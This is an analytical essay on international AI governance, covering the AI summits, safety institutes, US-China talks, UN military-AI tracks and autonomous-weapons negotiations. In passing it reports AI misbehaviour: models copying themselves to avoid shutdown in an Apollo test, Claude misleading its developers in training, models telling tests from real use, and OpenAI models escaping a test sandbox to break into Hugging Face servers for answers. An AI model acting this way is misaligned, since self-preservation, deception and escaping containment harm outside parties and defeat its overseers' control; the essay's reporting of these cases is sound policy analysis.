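Researchers had by then published some evidence. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that several models, including OpenAI's o1, had tried to copy themselves to a new server in a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. The same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed a version of Anthropic's Claude misleading its developers during training. Both experiments were artificial, and it was fair to doubt that they revealed a danger outside the laboratory. Bengio argued that where the possible harm is extreme, governments should act before scientists agree. Bouverot set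 a high bar for putting a subject on a summit programme, a step that commits nobody to a rule. France was among the thirty or so countries that backed Bengio's report, which describes loss of control as a risk that experts dispute.

Others welcomed the change because they had found Bletchley too narrow. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who was there, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face thought that talk of existential harm crowded out other concerns and gave policymakers little to act on. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked in London whether a faulty algorithm that takes away an old man's health cover is not existential for him.

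The Paris summit did not satisfy this group either. Claire Fernandez of the digital-rights network EDRi told Hersey that it had completely ignored AI's harms to people and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who takes the opposite side on priorities, also noticed that delegates heard little about present-day harms, although France had widened the programme to include work, culture and energy.

The fullest defence of this shift is *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) by Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University. He argued that politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction and afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a term loose enough to cover both far-fetched and real dangers. He counted amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, new kinds of cyberattack, and mass disinformation as real dangers, and he wanted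 official institutes to keep testing models for them. He therefore approved when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. He regretted only that Britain and the United States had not signed the summit statement, because their signatures would have made the change harder to reverse.

MacCarthy's distinction between real and speculative risks is reasonable, but the Paris statement doesn't follow it. The signatories dropped weapons and cyberattacks along with loss of control, and they left out the institutes whose work he praises. Of the dangers he called real, the statement kept only disinformation. His essay is a good argument for what Britain did afterwards, but not for what France did.

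Some critics saw Britain's refusal to sign as a commitment to the safety aims of the Bletchley summit. The government complained that the text did not adequately address "harder questions around national security", and Campos and Touzet read this as a possible sign that Britain would defend its safety work abroad. A year later the same government endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no firmer on those questions.

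The critics disagreed about the remedy. Campos and Touzet favoured the two-track summit that Velasco and colleagues had proposed, with a new forum as the fallback. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought steering the summits back to catastrophic risk would be a mistake. He argued that a separate process on the most advanced models would avoid quarrels over unrelated subjects and have a better chance of American support, because it required no regulation of the wider economy. He added that a serious international incident might make governments care about catastrophic risk again.

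### Scientists and officials carry on

The International AI Safety Report continued after interest in it at the summits had faded. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025, and about thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. According to Wildeford's summary in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the report found that progress in AI could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, that there was evidence of emerging risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and that methods for managing those risks were immature. Hersey reported that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, told Bengio in Paris that the report was "very, very long" and that she had got through 100 of the 400 pages in translation.

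The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, with more than 100 contributors, came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests a weaker guide to behaviour. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The report assesses evidence without recommending policy, and the declaration endorsed in New Delhi did not cite it.

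Governments that test AI models have their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the EU and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, agreed to cooperate. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with Kenya as a member but not China. Members have since tested models together, first in several languages and later as agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

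Britain then dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025. The United States did the same in June, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In Britain, at least, the earlier work continued after the change, since the institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about the danger that the renaming had seemed to set aside.

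Scientists also met without waiting for governments. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries gathered in Singapore, including staff from the leading American companies, Chinese universities and several official institutes. The Singapore Consensus, published the following month, lists research priorities for measuring a system's risk, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring them and intervening after release. Competitors can share such research because a better way to detect a dangerous fault helps everyone and gives away little commercial advantage.

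The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and bolder. They bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West, including Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The participants first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed limits for all AI systems, including that none should copy or improve itself without human approval or help design weapons of mass destruction. Later that year in Venice, they called for agreements on emergency preparedness, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to set limits that other countries can verify. The participants advise as individuals, and their proposals are not binding.

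The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although American and Chinese scientists both sit on the Panel. The Assembly asked the Panel to present a report every year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting with the July 2026 session in Geneva. That session drew far more countries than any safety forum, but the Dialogue has no power to adopt rules. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, in which catastrophic risk shares the time with development, access and human rights.

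Public campaigns, including a 2025 call for international red lines and a statement against building superintelligence, also took up catastrophic risk, as did legislators in the EU and some American states. But no intergovernmental forum that included both the United States and China took over the task ministers had set themselves in Seoul of deciding how much risk is too much. The institutes could test models but did not include China. The scientists' meetings included Chinese and American experts, but none of them could speak for a government.

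### Leaders return to the subject

On 25 September 2026, after President Donald Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries on risks and benefits, with a communication channel for incidents. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to mean the same thing, so the dialogue covers AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

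The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, but neither Washington nor Beijing has explained when to use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was unclear what would count as an incident or what one government would have to tell the other. This matters because a missile hotline works only if both sides know what a launch is, whereas a company may take days to discover that a model has broken into another company's computers, and may not want to tell its own government at once.

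China's account of the talks, as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), put more weight on misuse. Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a danger common to both countries, but still saw competition as an obstacle to cooperation.

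The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to some "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). China's record of the meeting was short and added little. Neither government has published a list of guardrails.

Three days before that meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations, which could threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI systems help make better AI systems, though some Chinese readers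 take the phrase more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But it is a single passage among many other complaints. Qing Yuan also objected to American export controls, to small groups of countries that bypass the UN, and to the exclusion of developing countries. The essay describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026, as a Chinese answer to the needs of the Global South. Qing Yuan does not call for slowing AI development, and jacquesthibs warned that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change of policy. Chinese officials can at least take its publication as a sign that they can discuss the subject without embarrassment.

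Britain has made the most concrete proposal. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 22 September 2026) reported that Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, was already planning to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for an AI agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. He named the agreement he wants the "Manchester Compact".

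The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

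These aims are less specific than what ministers planned in Seoul, because none sets a point at which a developer should stop. That could change, since Burnham promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. He also offered the institute's expertise to other governments.

The G20 has advantages as a forum. It includes the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil, so it is hard to call it a Western club, and Qing Yuan counted it among the bodies already doing useful work on AI. Its presidency sets the agenda, much as a summit host does. But its leaders normally issue texts by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken the compact to the level of the New Delhi declaration. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported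 that Burnham himself conceded the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

### How long the gap lasted, and why it closed

If a speech does not count as taking up a risk, catastrophic risk returned to the agenda with the American and Chinese agreement of 25 September 2026. That was 19 months after the Paris summit closed and 28 months after the Seoul ministers set their deadline. If the return is dated from Burnham's proposal instead, the gap after Paris was 21 months. The September agreement provides only for an exchange of views and a channel for incidents, so on a strict reading the decisive states had still not resumed work on rules by early December 2026.

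The Paris organisers seem to have caused only part of the gap. France interrupted work on thresholds by 27 countries and the EU, which had a plan and a date. That is more than the small island states had when negotiators cut their insurance scheme from the climate convention. But Washington and Beijing had no common process for writing rules before Paris, though they had agreed on a declaration at Bletchley and held official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. A different host might have obtained some proposals from the 27 countries and the EU. The United States would probably not have stayed in, since Trump had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI risks by the time the delegates arrived.

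Events in AI help explain why the subject came back when it did. In July 2026, for example, researchers were testing how well two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. They had relaxed the models' safeguards but had not given the models direct access to the internet. The models found a way out of the closed environment, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cybersecurity incident.

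*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), an article on *Qiushi*'s website by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), described the affair on 24 July. It compared the models to a pupil who climbs out of the examination hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers, and treated the case as proof that American policy pays too little attention to safety. Bouverot's argument of early 2025 is much harder to make after the affair. It was far from a catastrophe, because the models pursued a narrow goal and people stopped them, but the models had left the place where their developers meant to keep them and harmed an outside company.

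A second change was how quickly AI took over the work of building AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quoted a letter of 29 November to Burnham from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the director and research director of the AI Security Institute. They wrote that OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and that Anthropic had estimated that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work. De Zoete and Burnikell thought that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement, and that nobody has a reliable way to make a model act as its developers intend, though they described themselves as highly uncertain.

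In between, on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on AI as an alien kind of mind, in which he admitted that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align such systems, according to Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news report. Cyberattacks added to the pressure in Britain. Burnham said that criminals had mounted more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and he suspected that AI tools were used in the one that had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

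The link between these events and the leaders' change of tone is clearest for Britain, because Burnham asked for the institute's letter to be made public and quoted from it. His plan was in the press two months before the November attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it, though it may have made the plan more urgent. In China, the July incident appeared in the party's own publications four months before the *Qiushi* essay. But Xi had spoken about keeping AI safe and controllable on 17 July, too soon after the intrusion for it to be a likely cause. The evidence for Trump is thin. The September announcement came with a trade summit, after weeks of calls for stricter rules from well-known people in technology and politics.

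Diplomatic routine also explains part of the return. Britain, which put catastrophic risk on the agenda as host in 2023, is about to host again, and De Zoete, who ran its preparations for Bletchley, co-signed the letter to Burnham. A change of host could explain Burnham's proposal, but not the language in *Qiushi* or Trump's interest in guardrails. All three came within about ten weeks of each other, in countries that agree on little else, so a common cause in the technology is the likelier explanation.

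Catastrophic risk has not returned to the summits themselves. Switzerland can still put it on the programme for the next summit, which meets in Geneva five months before the G20 leaders are due to consider Burnham's compact.

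## Where did military AI go after the UN kept it out of its civilian talks?

Governments agreed to leave military AI out of the UN's civilian talks, whereas catastrophic risk faded from the AI summits because successive hosts chose to emphasize other topics. In 2025, negotiators writing the founding text of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue added a clause limiting both bodies to non-military AI, and they tightened it from draft to draft. By then, governments had been discussing military AI elsewhere for more than two years.

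### How the clause grew

UN members negotiated the *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* in New York from January 2025. The second revision uses the words "non-military domain" only when recalling that the Global Digital Compact's commitments applied in that domain. It put no such limit on the Panel. The Panel's task was to assess research on AI's "opportunities, risks, and impacts", which its members could have read as including military AI.

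The next United Nations draft, dated 24 June, was firmer. It added that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Digital Watch's summary of the changes, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, treated this as a clarification. The new sentence still left some room, because a body can study a subject that its founding resolution does not cover.

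Negotiators closed that gap in the fourth revision, which the United Nations circulated on 17 July. It extended the limit beyond the resolution to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which were to be "limited to the non-military domain" and were not to "refer to" military AI. The UN General Assembly adopted this wording without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

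The clause is in the preamble, which UN members usually use for background, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that assign tasks. A lawyer could therefore argue that it binds the Panel less strictly, but the Panel presents its report to governments, and a delegation that dislikes a chapter on targeting software can cite the clause, which every member accepted.

The drafts do not name the delegations that asked for the stricter wording, so we can only infer their motive, which was most likely a division of labour. By the summer of 2025 the Assembly had a separate item on military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe a clear separation within the UN between the two subjects in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. States that agree on little else keep to this separation. In November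 2026 the Assembly's economic committee passed a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and that text also leaves out military use, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

### What the Panel cannot study

The Panel summarises research, but the clause bars it from covering the existing research on military AI. One worry governments raised with the UN is that AI gives commanders less time to choose a target. If psychologists have measured how often people in a hurry accept a computer's wrong recommendation, the Panel can report what this means for doctors reading scans but not for officers choosing targets. It also cannot weigh evidence on whether AI makes accidental escalation between armed states more likely.

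The clause is hard to apply because armies and civilians use the same models. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project commissioned by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives examples from three countries. The French armed forces have a framework agreement with Mistral for models, software and services. The Chinese state arms maker Norinco showed a combat vehicle in 2025 that runs on a DeepSeek model. American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has confirmed the details. The use became part of a dispute between the two.

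Anything the Panel learns about such a model in civilian use is therefore useful to militaries as well. If a model invents facts when it summarises company reports, it will probably invent them when it summarises intelligence. But governments can learn little from such findings about conditions that rarely occur outside war, especially an enemy trying to deceive the system.

The divide between civilian and military AI also splits catastrophic risks. The Panel's remit presumably covers a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen but not a state that does so in a military laboratory, even if the model and the chemistry are identical. Bruun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating the dangers that civilian AI poses to peace as a subject separate from military AI. The Panel could do the same, as long as the harm starts with a civilian system.

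Without the clause, delegates might have spent the Dialogue's two days a year arguing about Gaza and Ukraine, and states with large armies might have refused to accept a Panel at all. With it, the Assembly adopted the terms without a vote. But the clause did not win lasting support from the United States, the largest military user of AI. A month later, the United States rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council and stayed away from its launch, and in February 2026 it voted against the Panel's membership.

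A separate military track is also a weaker substitute than it looks because it has no scientific panel. The closest equivalent was the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent group with a two-year mandate from the Dutch government. It published its report in September 2025 and has no successor that reports annually.

### European law draws the same line for other reasons

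Two European texts from 2024 also exempt military AI. One of them, the EU's AI Act, does not apply to systems that companies sell, or that governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the preamble, the legislators explained that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and that they considered public international law, which already governs lethal force in war, the better framework for military AI.

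The word "exclusively" makes this exemption easier to apply to shared models than the UN clause is. A company that offers one system to both hospitals and armies must comply with the Act, although an army's own use of the system stays exempt. If a police force takes over a system built for soldiers, the Act applies to that use. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Bruun and colleagues, so its promises under the code cover a general model even if the French army is a customer.

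The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from its work. A state also need not apply the convention to its security services, but those services must still respect international law, including human rights.

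Both exemptions exist largely because of limits on what the organisations may do. The General Assembly has no such limit, and its First Committee deals with disarmament. The Assembly's members chose to keep military AI away from the Panel, and they could reverse that decision without amending a treaty.

The EU has begun to mix civilian and military AI in its funding. In October 2025, the European Commission made defence one of eleven flagship sectors in its strategy for spreading the use of AI. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's habit of keeping the two apart. The AI Act still exempts military AI.

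### A separate track in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in its 2024 session, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Until then, governments had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits, brought a resolution to the First Committee straight after the second summit. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions and only Russia and North Korea against.

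Members affirmed that international law, including the law of war, applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning. They encouraged exchanges among states and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which already had their own talks under the CCW. They also stated that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The UN's civilian and military tracks thus exclude each other's subject. A general-purpose model used by both soldiers and civilians falls partly under each, and no UN body is responsible for examining both uses together.

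Secretary-General António Guterres published the collected views on military AI in June 2025, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn submissions from 73 states, and Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI. Guterres recommended a dedicated process on that subject, open to all.

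The Assembly created a more modest process. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and a written factual summary for the First Committee. Support had grown, but the United States and Israel had joined Russia, North Korea and Burundi in voting no. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year before (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

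In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States delegation said the country would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned of a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. The resolution would have set up a three-day discussion, so the delegation can only have been objecting to where that might lead. The delegation added that it welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN.

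The choice of forum was at most part of the reason for the US position, because the United States also pulled back from efforts outside the UN. Three months after that statement, it declined to endorse the REAIM text in Spain, and it had already stopped work on its own declaration.

A second resolution that session, proposed by Mexico, was narrower and more divisive. It called for humans to keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, and the other nuclear-armed states either did the same or abstained.

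The Geneva exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026 were the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, and the United States did not attend (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). American forces had already used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many participants worried that such tools leave people less time for judgement and multiply the effect of errors. Others warned about AI in nuclear command.

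The proposed remedies ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, and participants agreed only that they wanted to keep talking. In the autumn the UN adopted a Korean-Dutch resolution for the third year running, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

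The Assembly does not need consensus, so the majority could in principle go further without the United States or Russia. But according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a February 2026 analysis in Just Security, states would be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI in general if they moved the talks on autonomous weapons to the Assembly, because small delegations can't staff both.

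### An American declaration without American support

The United States had once led on this subject. On the last day of the Hague summit in February 2023, the Biden administration launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Endorsing states accept that their military use of AI must comply with the law of war and stay within a responsible human chain of command, and that relevant staff should be able to understand and audit how developers built a system. Grantland and colleagues found the declaration far more specific on this last point than the Hague summit's own text.

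By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). They included Japan, South Korea and most of Washington's European allies, but not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding, and its promise lay in the endorsing states' follow-up work. In 2024 they held a plenary meeting and formed working groups on assurance (checking that systems work as intended), accountability and oversight.

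They have not met in plenary since. The Trump administration paused all work on the declaration when it took office in 2025, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026). The text still exists and no state has to withdraw from it, but the arrangement is voluntary and relied on the US to call meetings, so it stalled when the US lost interest.

American domestic policy also changed in January 2026, when the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, issued an AI strategy. Just Security observed that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and that its main limit on use is "any lawful use". This standard is looser than the declaration's, because a commander can follow the law of war and still rely on a system that nobody has tested properly.

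### REAIM from The Hague to A Coruña

The REAIM summits have lasted longer because middle powers run them. Diplomats, officers, companies and academics attend.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending at the close; 45 by July | No | No |

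Most of these figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The later total for A Coruña is the number of states listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Ten governments signed after the summit, so the fall in signatories since Seoul shrank from about two-fifths at the summit's close to about a quarter by the summer.

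In A Coruña, governments endorsed 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. They also agreed to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security" (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters).

The organisers had wanted something more practical than the Seoul Blueprint, which Just Security found gave little detail on how to carry out its 20 actions. RSIS compared the result with the five core recommendations of the Global Commission, the expert group that the Dutch government had set up. Governments adopted two of them, which were to anchor military AI in ethics and law and to have national policies that guarantee human responsibility. They left out the other three, which called for a permanent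 dialogue, a network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

In 2024 China declined to support the Blueprint at a summit of middle powers, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Two months later, at a bilateral meeting in Lima, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text dropped the Blueprint's nuclear wording, but China still did not sign. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, used the meeting to explain the Chinese concept of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Beijing seems willing to discuss the principles but not to sign texts that others have drafted.

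### Why fewer governments signed

Delegates in A Coruña gave Waldersee several explanations. Some blamed tension between the United States and Europe, which made governments hesitant to sign joint texts while the alliance's direction was unclear. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government would like everyone to accept limits, but none wants to be held back while its adversaries are not. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

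RSIS also points to the delay, saying that momentum had gone by the time Spain held the summit in February 2026 instead of the second half of 2025. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, stress the uncertainty about Washington's position. States find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose, and both the American and the Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

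Brekelmans's dilemma cannot by itself explain a fall in signatures, because it was just as real in 2023, when more than 50 states signed. The other explanations concern things that changed between Seoul and A Coruña, and the Spanish list helps a little in choosing between them. Five EU members are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five lie on NATO's eastern flank and rely heavily on American protection, which fits the explanation about the alliance. Yet all five had co-sponsored resolution 80/58 the previous autumn, although the United States voted against it. They were willing to disagree with Washington about a meeting, though perhaps not about commitments that affected their own forces.

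That points towards Afina's explanation, with two reservations. Relations with Washington worsened between the two texts, above all over Greenland, and Finland, Norway and Ukraine signed despite having good reason to worry about Russia. Most likely, some governments declined to sign because the text was more specific, and others because of the American withdrawal. Cihon and colleagues described the first effect in treaties, and it seems to have occurred in A Coruña with a non-binding text.

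Some observers suspected that the new UN track had drawn governments away from the summits. RSIS calls this misleading because the same two countries sponsor both, and it sees the resolutions as a way to bring the summits' ideas to a larger audience. The voting partly supports RSIS, since the resolution received 167 votes and a government can easily support both tracks. But a foreign ministry that has already voted for the UN text may feel less need to endorse another, whatever the sponsors intended.

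### Will the summits continue?

In late February 2026, RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. The A Coruña summit had ended without a host for the next one, and after three outcome documents, governments could fairly ask what a fourth would add. RSIS thought any later summit should turn to practical ways of limiting how armed forces use AI.

On 19 June Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Harjani, who had co-written the February commentary, wrote in July that Kenya must now explain what the summits offer that the UN does not. UNIDIR (2026) reported that its director, Robin Geiss, had made a similar point in Spain, where he said REAIM was "at an inflection point" because UN processes were growing.

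Harjani argues that the summits are a better place than the General Assembly for technical matters, such as how to test military systems and how AI changes commanders' decisions. He suggests working groups on particular problems, an idea he takes from the paused American declaration, along with more regional consultations and a permanent platform for companies. There is a small precedent for the platform in A Coruña, where UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms that supply military AI, with Microsoft among the collaborators.

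Horowitz and Kahn also want the middle powers to go ahead, and to worry less about whether the United States and China take part. They argue that armed forces everywhere are adopting AI now and need good practice on how to use it safely. This is persuasive for the forty or so states that would learn from each other, but it does little about the risk of escalation between great powers, which nobody can reduce without their participation.

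### More forums, fewer great powers

Military AI was already being discussed separately when the Assembly adopted the clause. The Hague summit had met 30 months earlier, and the Assembly had adopted its own resolution on military AI eight months earlier. The clause confirmed an existing division, and military AI had never had a secure place on the civilian agenda, so removing it can hardly have delayed work on the subject.

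The clause also does not explain why the decisive states drew back. The United States turned against the UN resolution, the REAIM texts and its own declaration within about a year, after a change of administration, and it rejected the UN's civilian bodies as well. If the Panel had been free to study targeting software, Washington would probably have opposed it at least as strongly. The clause did prevent the Panel from giving all governments a regular scientific assessment of military AI. The Assembly could still arrange one when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session, because members agreed in resolution 79/325 that they may reconsider the terms of both bodies then.

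Military AI therefore moved quickly to other forums, but the states that matter most have become less willing to make commitments there. The REAIM summits produce more specific commitments than the General Assembly, but neither the United States nor China endorsed those from the most recent summit. The General Assembly includes every state, but its members have so far agreed only to exchange views.

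## Does a place on the agenda bring rules sooner? The case of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the contested AI risk that governments have kept longest on a formal agenda. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss them, and talks have continued since May 2014 with the United States, Russia and China taking part. The talks have produced eleven general principles, adopted in 2019, but no treaty. In November 2026 the members agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. This record suggests that being left off agendas is not the main reason rules on AI arrive late, since rules on these weapons would otherwise be far ahead of the rest.

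### How the subject reached governments

From 2004 a few academics, later organised as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The large humanitarian organisations ignored them for eight years.

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, explained silences of this kind by looking at the few organisations that nearly everyone else in a field works with and watches, whereas other scholars had looked at the people who invent a cause or the governments they try to persuade. In arms control, these gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch, a New York advocacy group, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war. They have the staff, money and access to diplomats that people with a new cause lack, and smaller groups tend to take a gatekeeper's choice as a judgement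 on whether a cause is worth their time. Carpenter compared two weapons that campaigners had succeeded in banning, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that they had left alone, depleted-uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons, and traced the difference largely to decisions inside the gatekeepers.

The following year Human Rights Watch took up one of her neglected cases, publishing a report in November 2012 that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, as Carpenter recounts in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. The campaign, Stop Killer Robots, opened in London in April 2013 and had 29 member organisations by mid-May. A UN human-rights expert raised the subject at the Human Rights Council that spring, and the CCW took it up in November. The issue had been neglected for eight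 years, but it reached an official agenda twelve months after a gatekeeper's report.

The technology had also advanced. By 2012 American drone strikes had made killing at a distance a public issue, and the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons within days of the Human Rights Watch report. These developments may partly explain Human Rights Watch's decision, but they explain much less of what the other groups did, since those groups had known the same facts a month earlier and stayed away. Carpenter's account, which she published beforehand, fits better.

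No government kept autonomous weapons off an agenda between 2004 and 2012, because nobody with influence had asked to put them on one. This was a nondecision much like those Bachrach and Baratz described, except that the people who made it favoured strict rules on weapons. A record that starts when a forum excludes a risk leaves out years like these. Carpenter also asked why the same groups sought to ban a weapon that did not yet exist before they turned to depleted uranium, which critics say has harmed the health of thousands of people in war zones.

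### One objection is enough

The CCW has acted early before. Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and the ICRC gathered experts to study the injuries. The United States first opposed a ban and later supported one, provided it covered only lasers meant to cause permanent blindness. Members adopted that ban by consensus in 1995, before armies were regularly using such weapons. A consensus rule can therefore produce a strong result if the largest military power supports it or does not object.

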